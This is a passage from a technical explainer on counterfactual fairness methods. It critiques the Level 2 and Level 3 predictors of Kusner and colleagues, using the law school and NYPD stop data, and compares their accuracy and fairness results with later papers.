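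The problem disappears in this example if the noise has the same spread in both groups, because the office then multiplies every residual by the same factor and the residual does not depend on the group. The law school model meets this condition for the GPA, since σ_G is the same for everyone, but not for the LSAT score. In a Poisson model of this kind, the information a score carries about K is proportional to the expected score. If one group's expected score is 20 percent lower, its scores carry 20 percent less information about K, compared with a fourfold difference in the example above.

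The effect on the law school data is therefore probably small. Generali Lince and colleagues measured the squared distance between the distributions of Fair K's predictions for Black and white students. It was 0.0011 to 0.0015 times that of a model without fairness constraints, so the distance itself was 3 to 4 percent as large. But they had used the first-year average to infer K, and this extra information may have reduced the gap. In Kim and Kim's Level 2 model, the distance between groups was about an eighth of the Full predictor's. Unequal information could explain part of that remaining distance, but so could a poorly fitting model.

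Reporting one random draw of U instead of the average would equalize the groups in the example, with 16 percent of each above 1. But the predictions would not be counterfactually fair, because an applicant with U = 1 would have an expected draw of 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. Applicants with identical records would also receive different predictions. The office could instead add random noise to group 0's records until they are as uninformative as group 1's. If the noise were drawn separately in each world, a person's prediction would have the same distribution in both worlds, but the office would lose information about group 0.

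Another conference reviewer of the 2017 paper named measurement error as a realistic condition that might cause particular problems, and asked for experiments on it. Later papers deal with uncertainty about the latent variable in several ways. Generali Lince and colleagues exclude it from their theory by assuming that a person's features and group determine the latent variable exactly, which they call a common assumption. In one simulation, they did add random error to the latent variable, and their own predictor's unfairness stayed below 0.05. But the error had the same spread in both groups, so the simulation did not cover the case above.

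*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) argues that data generally cannot identify the distribution of the background factors given a person's features and protected attributes, so it considers only predictors that use observed features. The example set this problem aside by assuming that the office knew the spread of the noise in each group. In practice, the office would get these figures from its causal model, and a different model could fit the same records but imply different values of U.

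Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi describe the Level 2 procedure in their *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020). They say the resulting predictor "tends to be more fair" than one trained on observed features alone, which is safer than claiming exact counterfactual fairness.

Rosenblatt and Witter make a much stronger claim. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), they present a theorem that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The average in the example violates parity, since 13 percent of one group and 8 percent of the other score above 1, so by their theorem it cannot be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues are more cautious. In their supplement, they derive parity only under conditions that include being able to work out the relevant background variables exactly from A and X, and they warn that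 parity does not follow otherwise.

### What the name of a latent variable assumes

Someone also has to decide what the latent variable in a Level 2 model represents. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a second case study in their supplement.

The New York Police Department has recorded details of every police stop since 2002, including whether the officer frisked or searched the person, used force, found a weapon or made an arrest. Kusner and colleagues used the 38,609 records of men stopped in 2014. Their model has a single latent variable, "Criminality", which influences these five outcomes. They include race as another cause of the outcomes because an officer's perception of whether someone is a criminal may depend on it. They assume that Criminality is independent of race, so a predictor could use it and be counterfactually fair under the model.

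Police arrested 12.1 percent of the 4,492 white men in the data and 19.8 percent of the 2,414 Black Hispanic men, the highest rate for any race recorded. Kusner and colleagues used the model to estimate how many arrests there would have been if every man had been of one race, with his Criminality unchanged:

| | Arrests | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Actual records | 5,659 | 14.7% |
| Every man white | 3,722 | 9.6% |
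| Every man Black Hispanic | 6,439 | 16.7% |

They conclude that, under the model's strong assumptions, race affects arrests. But the estimates do not fit those assumptions well. If Criminality has the same distribution in every race, making every man white should bring the arrest rate to about 12.1 percent, the actual rate for white men. That would be about 4,700 arrests, almost 1,000 more than the model's estimate. Making every man Black Hispanic should give about 7,600 arrests, not the model's 6,439. Perhaps the model fits the arrest rates poorly, the inferred Criminality is not independent of race, or the discrepancy comes from how the researchers turned probabilities into arrests.

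The variable's name is also a problem, because "criminality" sounds like a trait of the man the police stopped, but most of the evidence for it is what officers did. A man scores high if officers frisked him, searched him, used force and arrested him more than the model expects for someone of his race. An aggressive officer or a precinct that searches everyone could produce the same pattern. Renaming the variable "officer aggressiveness" would change none of the equations or estimates, but few people would then think it fair to use a man's score to predict his future behavior.

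The independence assumption is also harder to defend for these data than for the general population, because the records cover only men whom the police stopped. If officers stop Black men on weaker suspicion than white men, the Black men in the data will have lower Criminality on average, even if Criminality has the same distribution for both groups in the city as a whole. The reviewer who raised measurement error also called this kind of selection bias a serious threat to validity.

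Kusner and colleagues write that they "do not claim that this model has a solid theoretical basis". They describe Criminality as an index of other aspects of a person that the police have used and that are independent of race, and they offer the model only to illustrate how to carry out such an analysis. The caveat means that the model falls short of their own description of Level 2, which requires latent variables based on "explicit domain knowledge".

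Silva later emphasized that phrase in his reply to Rosenblatt and Witter. He accuses them of reification, meaning that they treat a mathematical construct as a real cause, and admits that he has made the same mistake. He writes that the interpretations given to latent variables in the 2017 paper are generally meant for teaching. In his view, they can be useful at Level 2 if the modeler provides an explicit measurement model, which states how each observed feature reflects the latent variable.

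The law school model does provide one, though its K is less a measure of knowledge than of how far a student's scores lie above or below what the model expects for their race and sex. What a student knows depends on their schooling, which may depend on race, but the model assumes that K has the same average in every racial group. K also includes anything else that raises some students' scores over those of others of the same race and sex, such as parents who can pay for private tutoring. Still, "knowledge" is easier to justify than "Criminality", because grades and exams at least attempt to measure what a student knows, while frisks and searches are police decisions.

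## How does Level 3 turn observed features into explanation terms?

A Level 3 model gives each feature its own error term, which Rosenblatt and Witter call an explanation term. This avoids the problem of naming a latent variable such as knowledge or criminality, but the modeler has to assume that chance plays no further role.

### The equations and the procedure

For Fair Add, their Level 3 predictor, Kusner and colleagues write the three law school scores as sums:

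GPA = b_G + w_GR·R + w_GS·S + ε_G

LSAT = b_L + w_LR·R + w_LS·S + ε_L

FYA = b_F + w_FR·R + w_FS·S + ε_F

Each ε is an error term, and the other symbols mean the same as at Level 2. The model no longer includes knowledge. It also no longer uses a Poisson distribution for the LSAT score, so race now changes that score by a fixed number of points instead of a percentage.

The error terms must be independent of race and sex, but they can have any distribution and can be correlated with one another. The method can therefore still work when the equations omit an effect of one feature on another. For example, if a higher GPA raises the LSAT score by c points per grade point but the equations omit this effect, subtracting the effects of race and sex from the LSAT score leaves ε_L + c·ε_G. Neither term depends on race or sex, so a predictor can still use the sum.

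Building Fair Add takes four steps:

1. Regress the GPA on race and sex in the training data, and do the same for the LSAT score.
2. Subtract each student's fitted values from their actual scores. The differences, called residuals, are estimates of ε_G and ε_L.
3. Train a model to predict the first-year average from the two residuals.
4. For a new applicant, subtract the fitted values for someone of their race and sex, and give the trained model the residuals.

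The procedure never uses ε_F, since an applicant has no first-year average yet.

Suppose the regressions give an applicant's group an expected LSAT score of 30 and GPA of 2.9, compared with 38 and 3.3 for another group. The applicant has an LSAT score of 34 and a GPA of 3.1, so the residuals are ε_L = 4 and ε_G = 0.2. If the trained model is Ŷ = 0.03ε_L + 0.4ε_G, the prediction is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. If the applicant belonged to the other group, the equations would give an LSAT score of 42 and a GPA of 3.5. Subtracting 38 and 3.3 leaves the same residuals, and therefore the same prediction.

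The method spread quickly because it needs only ordinary regressions. A 2018 tutorial at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, included it under the name ACF. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use it on the law school data to represent ordinary counterfactual fairness in a comparison with their own criteria. Rosenblatt and Witter describe Level 3 as a compromise between the simplicity of Level 1 and the complexity of Level 2, but Silva replies that it was never meant to be one. Level 3 is easier to compute than Level 2 but requires stronger assumptions.

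### Why not simply include race and sex?

In the red car example, a regression of Y on both X and A was fair without a separate subtraction because neither A nor X influenced Y. In the earlier examples about arrests and university success, one of them does influence Y. Kusner and colleagues work out both examples algebraically in their supplement. Both keep the equation X = αA + βU, and for simplicity we assume A has mean 0.

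In the crime scenario, A is a resident's race, X stands for their neighborhood and Y for arrests, which now depend on the neighborhood:

Y = γU + θX

Since U = (X − αA)/β, this is the same as

Y = (γ/β + θ)X − (αγ/β)A.

Y is an exact linear function of X and A, so least squares will find it. Writing the prediction in terms of U shows the problem:

Ŷ = (γ + βθ)U + αθa

Changing a resident's race from a to a′ changes the prediction by αθ(a′ − a). The change is zero only if race does not affect neighborhood (α = 0) or neighborhood does not affect arrests (θ = 0).

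In the university scenario, A is gender and Y = γU + ηA. The same substitution gives Ŷ = γU + ηa, which changes by η(a′ − a). The supplement gives a different coefficient on U in both scenarios, apparently because the derivation omits part of the covariance between X and Y. Its coefficient on a is still correct, as is its conclusion that both predictors are unfair.

Level 3 first computes X − αA, which equals βU, and then regresses Y on that alone:

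| Scenario | Outcome Y | Regression on X and A | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | γU | γU | γU |
| Crime | γU + θX | (γ + βθ)U + αθa | (γ + βθ)U |
| University | γU + ηA | γU + ηa | γU |

With the red car numbers (α = 2, β = 1, γ = 3) and θ = 1, the direct regression in the crime scenario is Ŷ = 4X − 6A. A resident with U = 1 gets a prediction of 5 if A = +1/2 and 3 if A = −1/2. The Level 3 predictor, 4(X − 2A), gives 4 in both cases.

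X has a weight of 4 in both formulas because, when every step is a linear regression on the same data, the weights on the residuals always equal the weights on the original features in a regression that includes A. An extra LSAT point therefore changes the prediction by the same amount in Fair Add as in a linear Full predictor, and both rank applicants of the same race and sex in the same order. Fair Add differs only by removing the part of the first-year average that race and sex alone predict.

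### Does Level 3 extract the most information?

Kusner and colleagues write that using the error terms "maximizes the information extracted by the fair predictor". Their reason is that an applicant's race, sex and scores determine the error terms exactly. The scores can also be recovered from the error terms, race and sex, so the subtraction removes no other information from the record. Level 2, by contrast, turns the same record into a range of likely values for K.

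Exact calculation also avoids the unfairness that averaging over an uncertain latent variable can cause at Level 2.

But Level 3 gains less information over Level 2 than the wording suggests. If the Level 2 equations were linear, with the same amount of noise for everyone, an applicant's expected K would be a weighted sum of the same two residuals. If that model were also correct, regressing the first-year average on the residuals would give those weights too, and the best predictors at the two levels would be identical. Level 3 has an advantage when a single shared factor does not capture everything useful in the scores. For example, LSAT scores might partly reflect reading speed, which also helps in law school exams but has little effect on undergraduate grades. Fair Add can then give the LSAT residual extra weight, while Fair K can use the scores only to estimate K.

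### One error term for every world

This exactness requires an assumption about what would stay the same if a person belonged to another group. Silva explains it with the equation X = A + ε. The equation describes averages and noise, but it also means that a person's ε stays the same under every value of A. Anyone who knows the person's actual X can then calculate what it would be under any other value of A, since changing A from a to a′ changes X by exactly a′ − a.

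An applicant's LSAT residual reflects ability, effort, tutoring and how well they slept before the exam. Level 3 requires the combined effect of these factors to be the same number of points in every group. Suppose an applicant scored 4 points above their group's average because of an expensive preparation course. The model assumes they would also have scored 4 points above average in the other group, even if nobody there could have afforded the course.

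Consider two groups with normally distributed LSAT scores. Group 1 has a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 6, while group 2 has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4. An applicant from group 2 scores 34. What would they have scored in group 1?

The additive model keeps the applicant 4 points above their group's mean, which gives 42. But 34 is also one standard deviation above the mean of group 2, higher than 84 percent of its members. If the applicant keeps the same rank instead, they should be one standard deviation above the mean of group 1, at 44.

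| What carries over | Score in group 1 | Share of group 1 with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Points above the average | 42 | 75% |
| Rank within the group | 44 | 84% |
| Rank, but reversed | 32 | 16% |

The data can rule out the first row. If nothing influences group membership and the records are a representative sample, group 2's counterfactual scores should have the same distribution as group 1's actual scores. Adding 8 points to every score gives the right mean but leaves the standard deviation at 4 instead of 6.

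Keeping ranks gives the right distribution, but so does reversing them, so that the best scorers in one group would have been the worst in the other. The scores alone cannot exclude this reversal, absurd as it is, because each person has a score in only one group. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could not rule it out. Silva similarly writes that no experiment could distinguish a model in which each value of A has its own error term from one with a shared error term, although the choice matters for fairness. He uses a pair of these separate error terms to argue that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

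Kusner and colleagues accept this. Once a model has passed the available tests, they regard its remaining assumptions as "conjectures formulated according to the best of our knowledge". Silva adds that the 2017 paper used single error terms to illustrate the method and did not claim that they suit every problem.

### Uncorrelated residuals may still depend on race and sex

The equations require error terms that are independent of race and sex, but a regression guarantees only that the residuals are uncorrelated with them. Least-squares weights minimize the sum of squared errors. If the residuals were correlated with race, a slightly different weight on race would reduce that sum further. The correlation is therefore zero on any training data, even if the causal model is wrong.

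Independence is a stronger condition because it requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every group. In the LSAT example, the residuals average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is still 6 in group 1 and 4 in group 2. If a school admitted everyone with a residual above 6, it would admit 16 percent of group 1 but 7 percent of group 2.

The averages can also go wrong when there are two protected attributes. The law school equations have one effect for race and one for sex, so they assume that the gap between men and women is the same in every racial group. Suppose it isn't, and that the four combinations have equal numbers of students:

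| | Mean LSAT score | Fitted value | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, men | 38 | 37 | +1 |
| Group 1, women | 38 | 39 | −1 |
| Group 2, men | 28 | 29 | −1 |
| Group 2, women | 32 | 31 | +1 |

The mean residual is zero for each racial group and for each sex, so the residuals are uncorrelated with both attributes. But within group 2, the mean residual is one point below zero for men and one point above zero for women. Adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of sex differ by race, would give each combination of race and sex its own fitted mean and remove this error.

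*Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023) allows any machine learning method to estimate what the protected attributes predict, for the outcome as well as the features. Such a method can find interactions that nobody thought to include. The approach still assumes that the effects of the protected attributes are simply added to the effects of everything else, so it does not correct for differences in spread between groups.

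Even if each residual is independent of race on its own, the pair may not be. Suppose both residuals have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, but their correlation is 0.5 in group 1 and 0 in group 2. A predictor that adds them has a standard deviation of 1.73 in group 1 and 1.41 in group 2.

Unlike the shared error term, independence can be checked by comparing the residuals of different groups. Kusner and colleagues note in their supplement that data can also show whether the predictions satisfy demographic parity, as they must if the model is right. Rosenblatt and Witter report in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the law school residuals fail a test of independence. A failure shows that the additive equations are wrong, at least for the data at hand, but a pass would be much weaker evidence that they are right, since the rank-reversing model would pass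 too.

### Keeping ranks instead of residuals

One simple way to correct for unequal spreads is to divide each residual by its group's standard deviation. The applicant with 34 points then has a value of 4/4 = 1, the same as someone in group 1 with 44. If the residuals in each group are normally distributed, applicants with the same value also have the same percentile rank within their groups. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) extends this rank matching to distributions of any shape and to features that influence one another.

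They give the example of a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan. Gender influences education and salary, and education also influences salary. The method translates every woman's record into the one she would have had as a man, working from causes to effects:

1. Find the woman's education rank among women. If she has more education than 60 percent of them, give her the level x̃₁ that exceeds the education of 60 percent of men.
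2. Find her salary rank among women with her actual level of education, x₁. Give her the salary with the same rank among men whose education is x̃₁.
3. Adapt the repayment outcomes in the training data in a similar way.
4. Train any model on the adapted records.

The second step compares her salary with those of equally educated women because the first step has already accounted for education. Plečko and Meinshausen estimate the ranks with quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate a whole distribution instead of just its average.

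The method is named for its assumption that a person's ranks would stay the same if A changed. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) connects this assumption to optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For a single feature, matching ranks does this. If both distributions are normal, the resulting map is a straight line, which in the LSAT example is 38 + 1.5(x − 30). The additive shift is also a straight line, 38 + (x − 30), and the two coincide when the groups have equal spreads.

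A companion chapter to that paper, *Fairadapt*, applies the method of Plečko and Meinshausen to Black and white students in the law school data. It assumes that GPA influences the LSAT score. These are the results for two students with the same GPA:

| | Actual GPA and LSAT | Counterfactual GPA and LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Black student | 2.8 and 29 | 3.25 and 37.6 (as white) |
| White student | 2.8 and 34 | 2.5 and 26 (as Black) |

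The Black student gains 0.45 grade points, but the white student loses 0.30. In an additive model, the gain and the loss would be equal. The chapter also gives both versions of each record to an unaware model that estimates the chance of an above-median first-year average. Its estimate for the Black student rises from 30 to 51 percent with the counterfactual record, so the unaware model is far from counterfactually fair if these counterfactuals are right.

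Matching ranks has a practical advantage over shifting scores. LSAT scores in the law school data run from 11 to 48, so adding 8 points to everyone in group 2 would push any score above 40 past the highest in the data. Matching ranks taken from the actual scores always gives a score that someone in the other group achieved.

The method also offers some protection if its central assumption is false and people's ranks would have changed. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that the adapted features still have the same distribution in every group, provided that nothing influences A and the estimated distributions are accurate. Any predictor that uses only these features then satisfies demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness still requires the ranks to stay the same, an assumption they say nobody can test, "not even in principle".

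They give several reasons to accept the assumption anyway. Matching ranks changes the data as little as possible and preserves the order of people who otherwise have the same background. Many genetic and family influences would have been the same if a woman had been born male. They also find it hard to see how very successful people could fairly lose their high ranks in the counterfactual world. The point about genes and family is the most relevant because it concerns what would actually have happened. Changing the data as little as possible is mathematically convenient, but a person's life as a member of another group need not be as similar as possible to their actual life.

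Ties cause another problem, because people with identical records can get different predictions. Suppose 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men have no degree. To make the distributions match, some women without a degree must be given one in the adapted data. Plečko and Meinshausen choose them at random, so each has a 1/3 probability of receiving a degree.

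## How do the levels score against simpler predictors on the law school data?

Kusner and colleagues compared Fair K and Fair Add with the Full and unaware predictors on the law school data. They trained each model on 80 percent of the students and measured its errors on the other 20 percent, about 4,360 people.

| Predictor | What it uses | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT score, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
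| Unaware | LSAT score and GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of the LSAT score and GPA | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The paper calls all four models logistic regressions. Logistic regression normally predicts categories, not scores, but later tests with linear regression gave very similar errors. *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*, a replication with public code, got close to the paper's figures for all four models: 0.873 for Full, 0.896 for unaware, 0.918 for Fair Add and 0.936 for Fair K.

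Kusner and colleagues conclude that fairness requires giving up "a small amount of accuracy". Fair Add's error is 5 percent higher than Full's. To judge whether that is small, we need to know the error of a predictor that used no information about the applicants.

### The error of giving everyone the average

If a school predicted the mean first-year average for every applicant, its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of those averages. A true Level 1 predictor would have the same RMSE, because these data contain no features that Level 1 can use.

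Kusner and colleagues do not report this number, but other tests on the same data make it possible to estimate it. Some researchers report R², the share of the variance in the outcome that a predictor explains, along with the RMSE:

R² = 1 − RMSE² / SD²

In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2023), a linear Full predictor has an RMSE of 0.870 and an R² of 0.120. The outcome's standard deviation, which is the RMSE of always predicting the mean, must then be 0.870/√0.880, or about 0.93. The unaware predictor's figures give the same value. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports an RMSE of 0.952 for a constant predictor and 0.896 for Full, on a sample of only white, Black and Asian students.

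Full explains 11 to 12 percent of the variance in both papers. If it did so in the 2017 test too, the standard deviation there was about 0.93, which gives these results:

| Predictor | RMSE | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.873 | 12% |
| Unaware | 0.894 | 8% |
| Fair Add | 0.918 | 3% |
| Fair K | 0.929 | 0.2% |
| The same mark for everyone (Level 1) | about 0.93 | 0% |

The two lowest shares are sensitive to the estimate of the standard deviation. If it were 0.94, Fair Add would explain 5 percent of the variation in students' marks and Fair K 2 percent. Under either estimate, even the Full predictor explains little of the variation, the fair predictors lose most of that, and Fair K is hardly better than predicting the same mark for everyone.

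### Where the accuracy goes

Fair Add explains less variance than Full because it uses only residuals that are uncorrelated with race and sex. The variance that a linear Full predictor explains is the sum of what race and sex explain on their own and what the residuals explain, and Fair Add keeps only the second part. This split is exact on the training data and approximate on new students. In the 2017 test, race and sex would account for about 9 of Full's 12 percentage points and the residuals for the other 3.

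If discrimination caused the group differences that Fair Add removes, a fair predictor is supposed to leave them out. The omission still counts as error in RMSE, which compares predictions with the marks students actually received.

The same split shows why the unaware predictor did better than Fair Add. No linear predictor built from the LSAT score and GPA can explain more of the variation within groups than Fair Add does. At least 5 of the unaware predictor's 8 percentage points must therefore come from differences between groups, with the LSAT score and GPA acting as proxies for race and sex. Its lower RMSE doesn't mean it is better at predicting differences between applicants of the same race and sex.

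Fair K's loss is harder to justify. If its equations had been linear and correct, with equal noise for everyone, Fair K could have matched Fair Add. But the Level 2 model uses a Poisson distribution for the LSAT score, which at a mean of 37 has a standard deviation of √37, or about 6.1. Half the students in the data scored between 33 and 41, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6. In the model, chance can therefore account for nearly all the variation in LSAT scores, so a high score is only weak evidence of knowledge.

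The model has a similar problem with the first-year average. It assumes a standard deviation of 1 among students with the same knowledge, race and sex, but the standard deviation among all students is only about 0.93.

FairLearning trains on separate draws of K, which would reduce accuracy further. If GPA and LSAT scores explained 30 percent of the variance in K, this alone would remove about half of what the predictor could have explained. Fair K's poor score may therefore be due more to this particular model and training method than to Level 2 in general. Ma and colleagues used the same causal graph, and their Level 2 predictor had an RMSE of 0.932, compared with 0.952 for their constant predictor. It therefore explained about 4 percent of the variance.

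### The fairness check

Kusner and colleagues measured accuracy on real students but fairness on simulated ones. They assumed their fitted Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate students' scores, first with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex. They fitted the Full and unaware predictors to both sets of data and compared the distributions of the predictions. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, the two distributions should match.

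The Full predictor's distributions differed for every change of race, and the unaware predictor's also differed, but by less. Changing sex made almost no difference to either predictor, because sex has very little effect on GPA and LSAT scores in the fitted model.

"Counterfactual Fairness" did not run this check on Fair K or Fair Add. Fair K would have passed more or less by definition, because it is built on the K of the same model. Fair Add might not have passed, because race changes the LSAT score by a percentage in the Level 2 model and by a fixed number of points in Fair Add.

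For example, suppose the expected LSAT score is 38 in one group and 20 percent lower, or 30.4, in another. If an applicant's knowledge raises the expected score by 10 percent, the residual would be 3.8 points above the group average in the first group and 3.04 in the second. With a weight of 0.03 per point, changing the applicant's race would change the prediction by about 0.02, so the unfairness would be small but not zero.

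The check is also weaker than the definition, because changes to individual predictions can balance out. The definition applies one fixed predictor to both versions of a person, but the paper's wording suggests that the researchers trained a separate predictor on each set of data. If so, a difference could come from the new predictor as well as from the new scores.

Ma and colleagues later measured a Level 2 predictor in a similar way. They assumed the 2017 model was correct, used it to generate counterfactual students and measured the distance between the predictions. On their scale, the distance was 65.7 for Full, 10.1 for unaware and 0.02 for the Level 2 predictor. This fills a gap in the 2017 experiment, but it is a valid test of fairness only if the Level 2 model is correct.

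### Does the check assume its own answer?

In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method is bound to do well because the experiments rely on a model that obeys the method's assumptions. They reply that this criticism is "not warranted" because machine learning researchers usually assess causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold, and then study how competing methods behave with limited data. Kusner and colleagues treat validation of the causal model as a separate step with its own literature, and leave robustness to later work on approximate fairness.

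This is a reasonable defence of simulations in general, because a method that fails even when its assumptions are true isn't worth trying elsewhere. But it doesn't fit the 2017 check very well. A study of limited data would vary the number of students and measure how unfair Fair K and Fair Add become when their equations are estimated imprecisely. The paper does neither. The check does show that *if* the Level 2 model is roughly right, the Full and unaware predictors treat applicants differently because of their race.

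### Six algorithms on the same data

Rosenblatt and Witter published a larger comparison in 2023. They divided students into four groups, using two values each for race and sex, and tested six algorithms: their versions of Levels 1, 2 and 3, the Full predictor, and two they call Listing 1 and Listing 2. The last two rescale the Full predictor's predictions within each group so that all groups have similar distributions.

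Listing 1 is meant for predictions that are normally distributed. If ȳ is a student's Full prediction, the new prediction is

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all Full predictions, and μₐ and σₐ are those of the student's own group.

Suppose a tenth of the students belong to a group with a mean prediction of −0.45, while the others have a mean of 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups. Taken together, the predictions then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Consider a student in the smaller group whose Full prediction is −0.25:

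1. Subtract the group's mean: −0.25 − (−0.45) = 0.2.
2. Divide by the group's standard deviation: 0.2/0.2 = 1. The student is one standard deviation above the group's average.
3. Multiply by the overall standard deviation and add the overall mean: 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

A student in the larger group with a Full prediction of 0.25 is also one standard deviation above average, and also gets 0.25.

Listing 2 matches ranks instead and works for any distribution. If the predictions in each group are normally distributed, the student in the example is ahead of 84 percent of the smaller group, so Listing 2 assigns the student the value that exceeds 84 percent of all Full predictions, which is about 0.24. The formula printed in the paper applies its two steps in the wrong order, but Silva gives a corrected version that matches the text's description.

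Neither algorithm needs a causal graph, a latent variable or a structural equation. Both need the student's race and sex, as Levels 2 and 3 do. These were the errors:

| Algorithm | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 |
| Listing 1 | 0.919 |
| Listing 2 | 0.921 |
| "Level 1" (unawareness) | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 |

The example above helps explain why the rescaled predictions were less accurate than Level 3. A linear Level 3 predictor would remove the difference between the group averages and leave the student 0.2 above the overall mean. Listing 1 stretches this to 0.25 because the overall standard deviation, σ, includes the gap between the groups that the algorithm is meant to remove. Its predictions therefore fall too far from the mean in both directions. Replacing σ with the typical standard deviation within groups would fix this, and would make Listing 1 almost the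 same as Level 3 when the groups have similar spreads.

### Testing whether the groups differ

Rosenblatt and Witter measured fairness with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The test ranks all the students from lowest prediction to highest and averages the ranks in each group. The statistic H is the share of the variance in ranks that lies between groups, multiplied by one less than the number of students. With four groups that do not differ, H averages about 3 and exceeds 7.8 in one sample out of 20.

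| What they tested | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 latent variable | 0.347 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 GPA residual | 10.8 | 0.013 |
| Level 3 LSAT residual | 84.6 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Level 2 predictions | 0.346 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 predictions | 69.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| "Level 1" predictions | 221 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Full predictions | 829 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Listing 1 predictions | 0.165 | 0.983 |
| Listing 2 predictions | 0.035 | 0.998 |

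Level 2 and both rescaling algorithms pass. Level 3 fails, mainly because of its LSAT residual. This is consistent with how a residual can still depend on race after a regression has removed the correlation.

The tiny p-values make Level 3's failure look worse than it is. The test statistic, H, grows with the number of students, so in a large sample even a modest difference between groups can produce a tiny p-value. If the test covered 4,000 students, group membership would account for about 21 percent of the variance in ranks for Full, 5.5 percent for unawareness and 1.7 percent for Level 3. On this measure, Level 3 removed more than nine tenths of the difference between groups found with Full.

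Level 2's pass also calls for caution. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the test can miss differences between groups that have the same median. The two groups in the earlier example with unequal noise would pass it, even though their Level 2 estimates had different spreads. A predictor that has almost no information about students can also easily produce similar predictions for each group. If Full explained 12 percent of the variance here as well, the standard deviation was about 0.94, and Level 2's RMSE of 0.936 was again barely better than predicting the same grade for everyone.

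All these tests measure demographic parity, not counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter gave Levels 2 and 3 a perfect score for counterfactual fairness without testing them, reasoning that their predictors use only latent variables, which do not change when the protected attribute does. Critics objected to the same assumption in the 2017 paper.

Silva objects to the statement that Level 3 "ostensibly" satisfies counterfactual fairness but fails the independence test. He argues that a predictor can only be counterfactually fair relative to a causal model, so such statements are meaningless if the model is wrong. He is right that the failure doesn't refute the definition. But it is still a problem for a school that wants to use Level 3, because the additive model that Kusner and colleagues used to illustrate their method on the law school data doesn't seem to fit that data.

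### Do the simple algorithms win?

Rosenblatt and Witter's results support only part of their claim that their two simple algorithms outperform all three levels in fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

Both algorithms clearly beat Level 2. They had lower errors, passed the same test, and didn't require inferring a latent variable. Inferring one took more than 45 hours of sampling in *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*. Rescaling existing predictions takes only a few lines of code.

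Level 3 was more accurate than the other two predictors, with an RMSE of 0.908 compared with 0.919 and 0.921. The other two came closer to demographic parity, so the choice depends on whether accuracy or parity matters more. Level 3 isn't much slower, since it requires only two extra regressions.

The algorithm labeled Level 1 was actually unawareness, so its results don't show how Level 1 performs. Rosenblatt and Witter say they made the substitution because features unaffected by protected attributes are so rare in practice. A true Level 1 predictor would have been the least accurate of the six, or nearly the least, and would have satisfied demographic parity perfectly.

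Rosenblatt and Witter count the simple algorithms as counterfactually fair because of a theorem that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can become counterfactually fair after a trivial change. Silva rejects that theorem. If he is right, the two algorithms achieved demographic parity easily, but nobody has shown that they would give an applicant the same prediction if that applicant had been of another race.

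Rosenblatt and Witter repeated their experiments on two more datasets. One contains real loan applications from the Home Credit Default Risk competition, for which they drew up a causal model by hand. The other is synthetic health care data they generated from their own causal model, so the model was certain to be correct. They write that both confirm their findings, but the paper gives no figures for either. The health care results would be especially useful, because a Level 3 failure there could not be due to a wrong causal graph.

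### Where the tests disagree

The two main experiments put the predictors in a different order. In 2017 the unaware predictor was more accurate than both fair ones. In 2023 it was less accurate than Level 3 and hardly better than Level 2. Other tests on the same data help to decide which order is more credible:

| Test | Same mark for everyone | Full | Unaware | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
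| Kusner and colleagues | about 0.93 | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.918 |
| *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference* | about 0.93 | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.936 | 0.918 |
| Duong and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.870 | 0.889 | – | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.952 | 0.896 | 0.909 | 0.932 | – |
| Kim and Kim, linear regression | about 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Rosenblatt and Witter | about 0.94 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.908 |

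The figures marked "about" assume that Full explains 12 percent of the variance. Duong and colleagues also tested fair predictors based on two different causal diagrams, but did not assign them to levels. With linear regression, their errors were 0.906 and 0.914, so these predictors too were less accurate than the unaware predictor.

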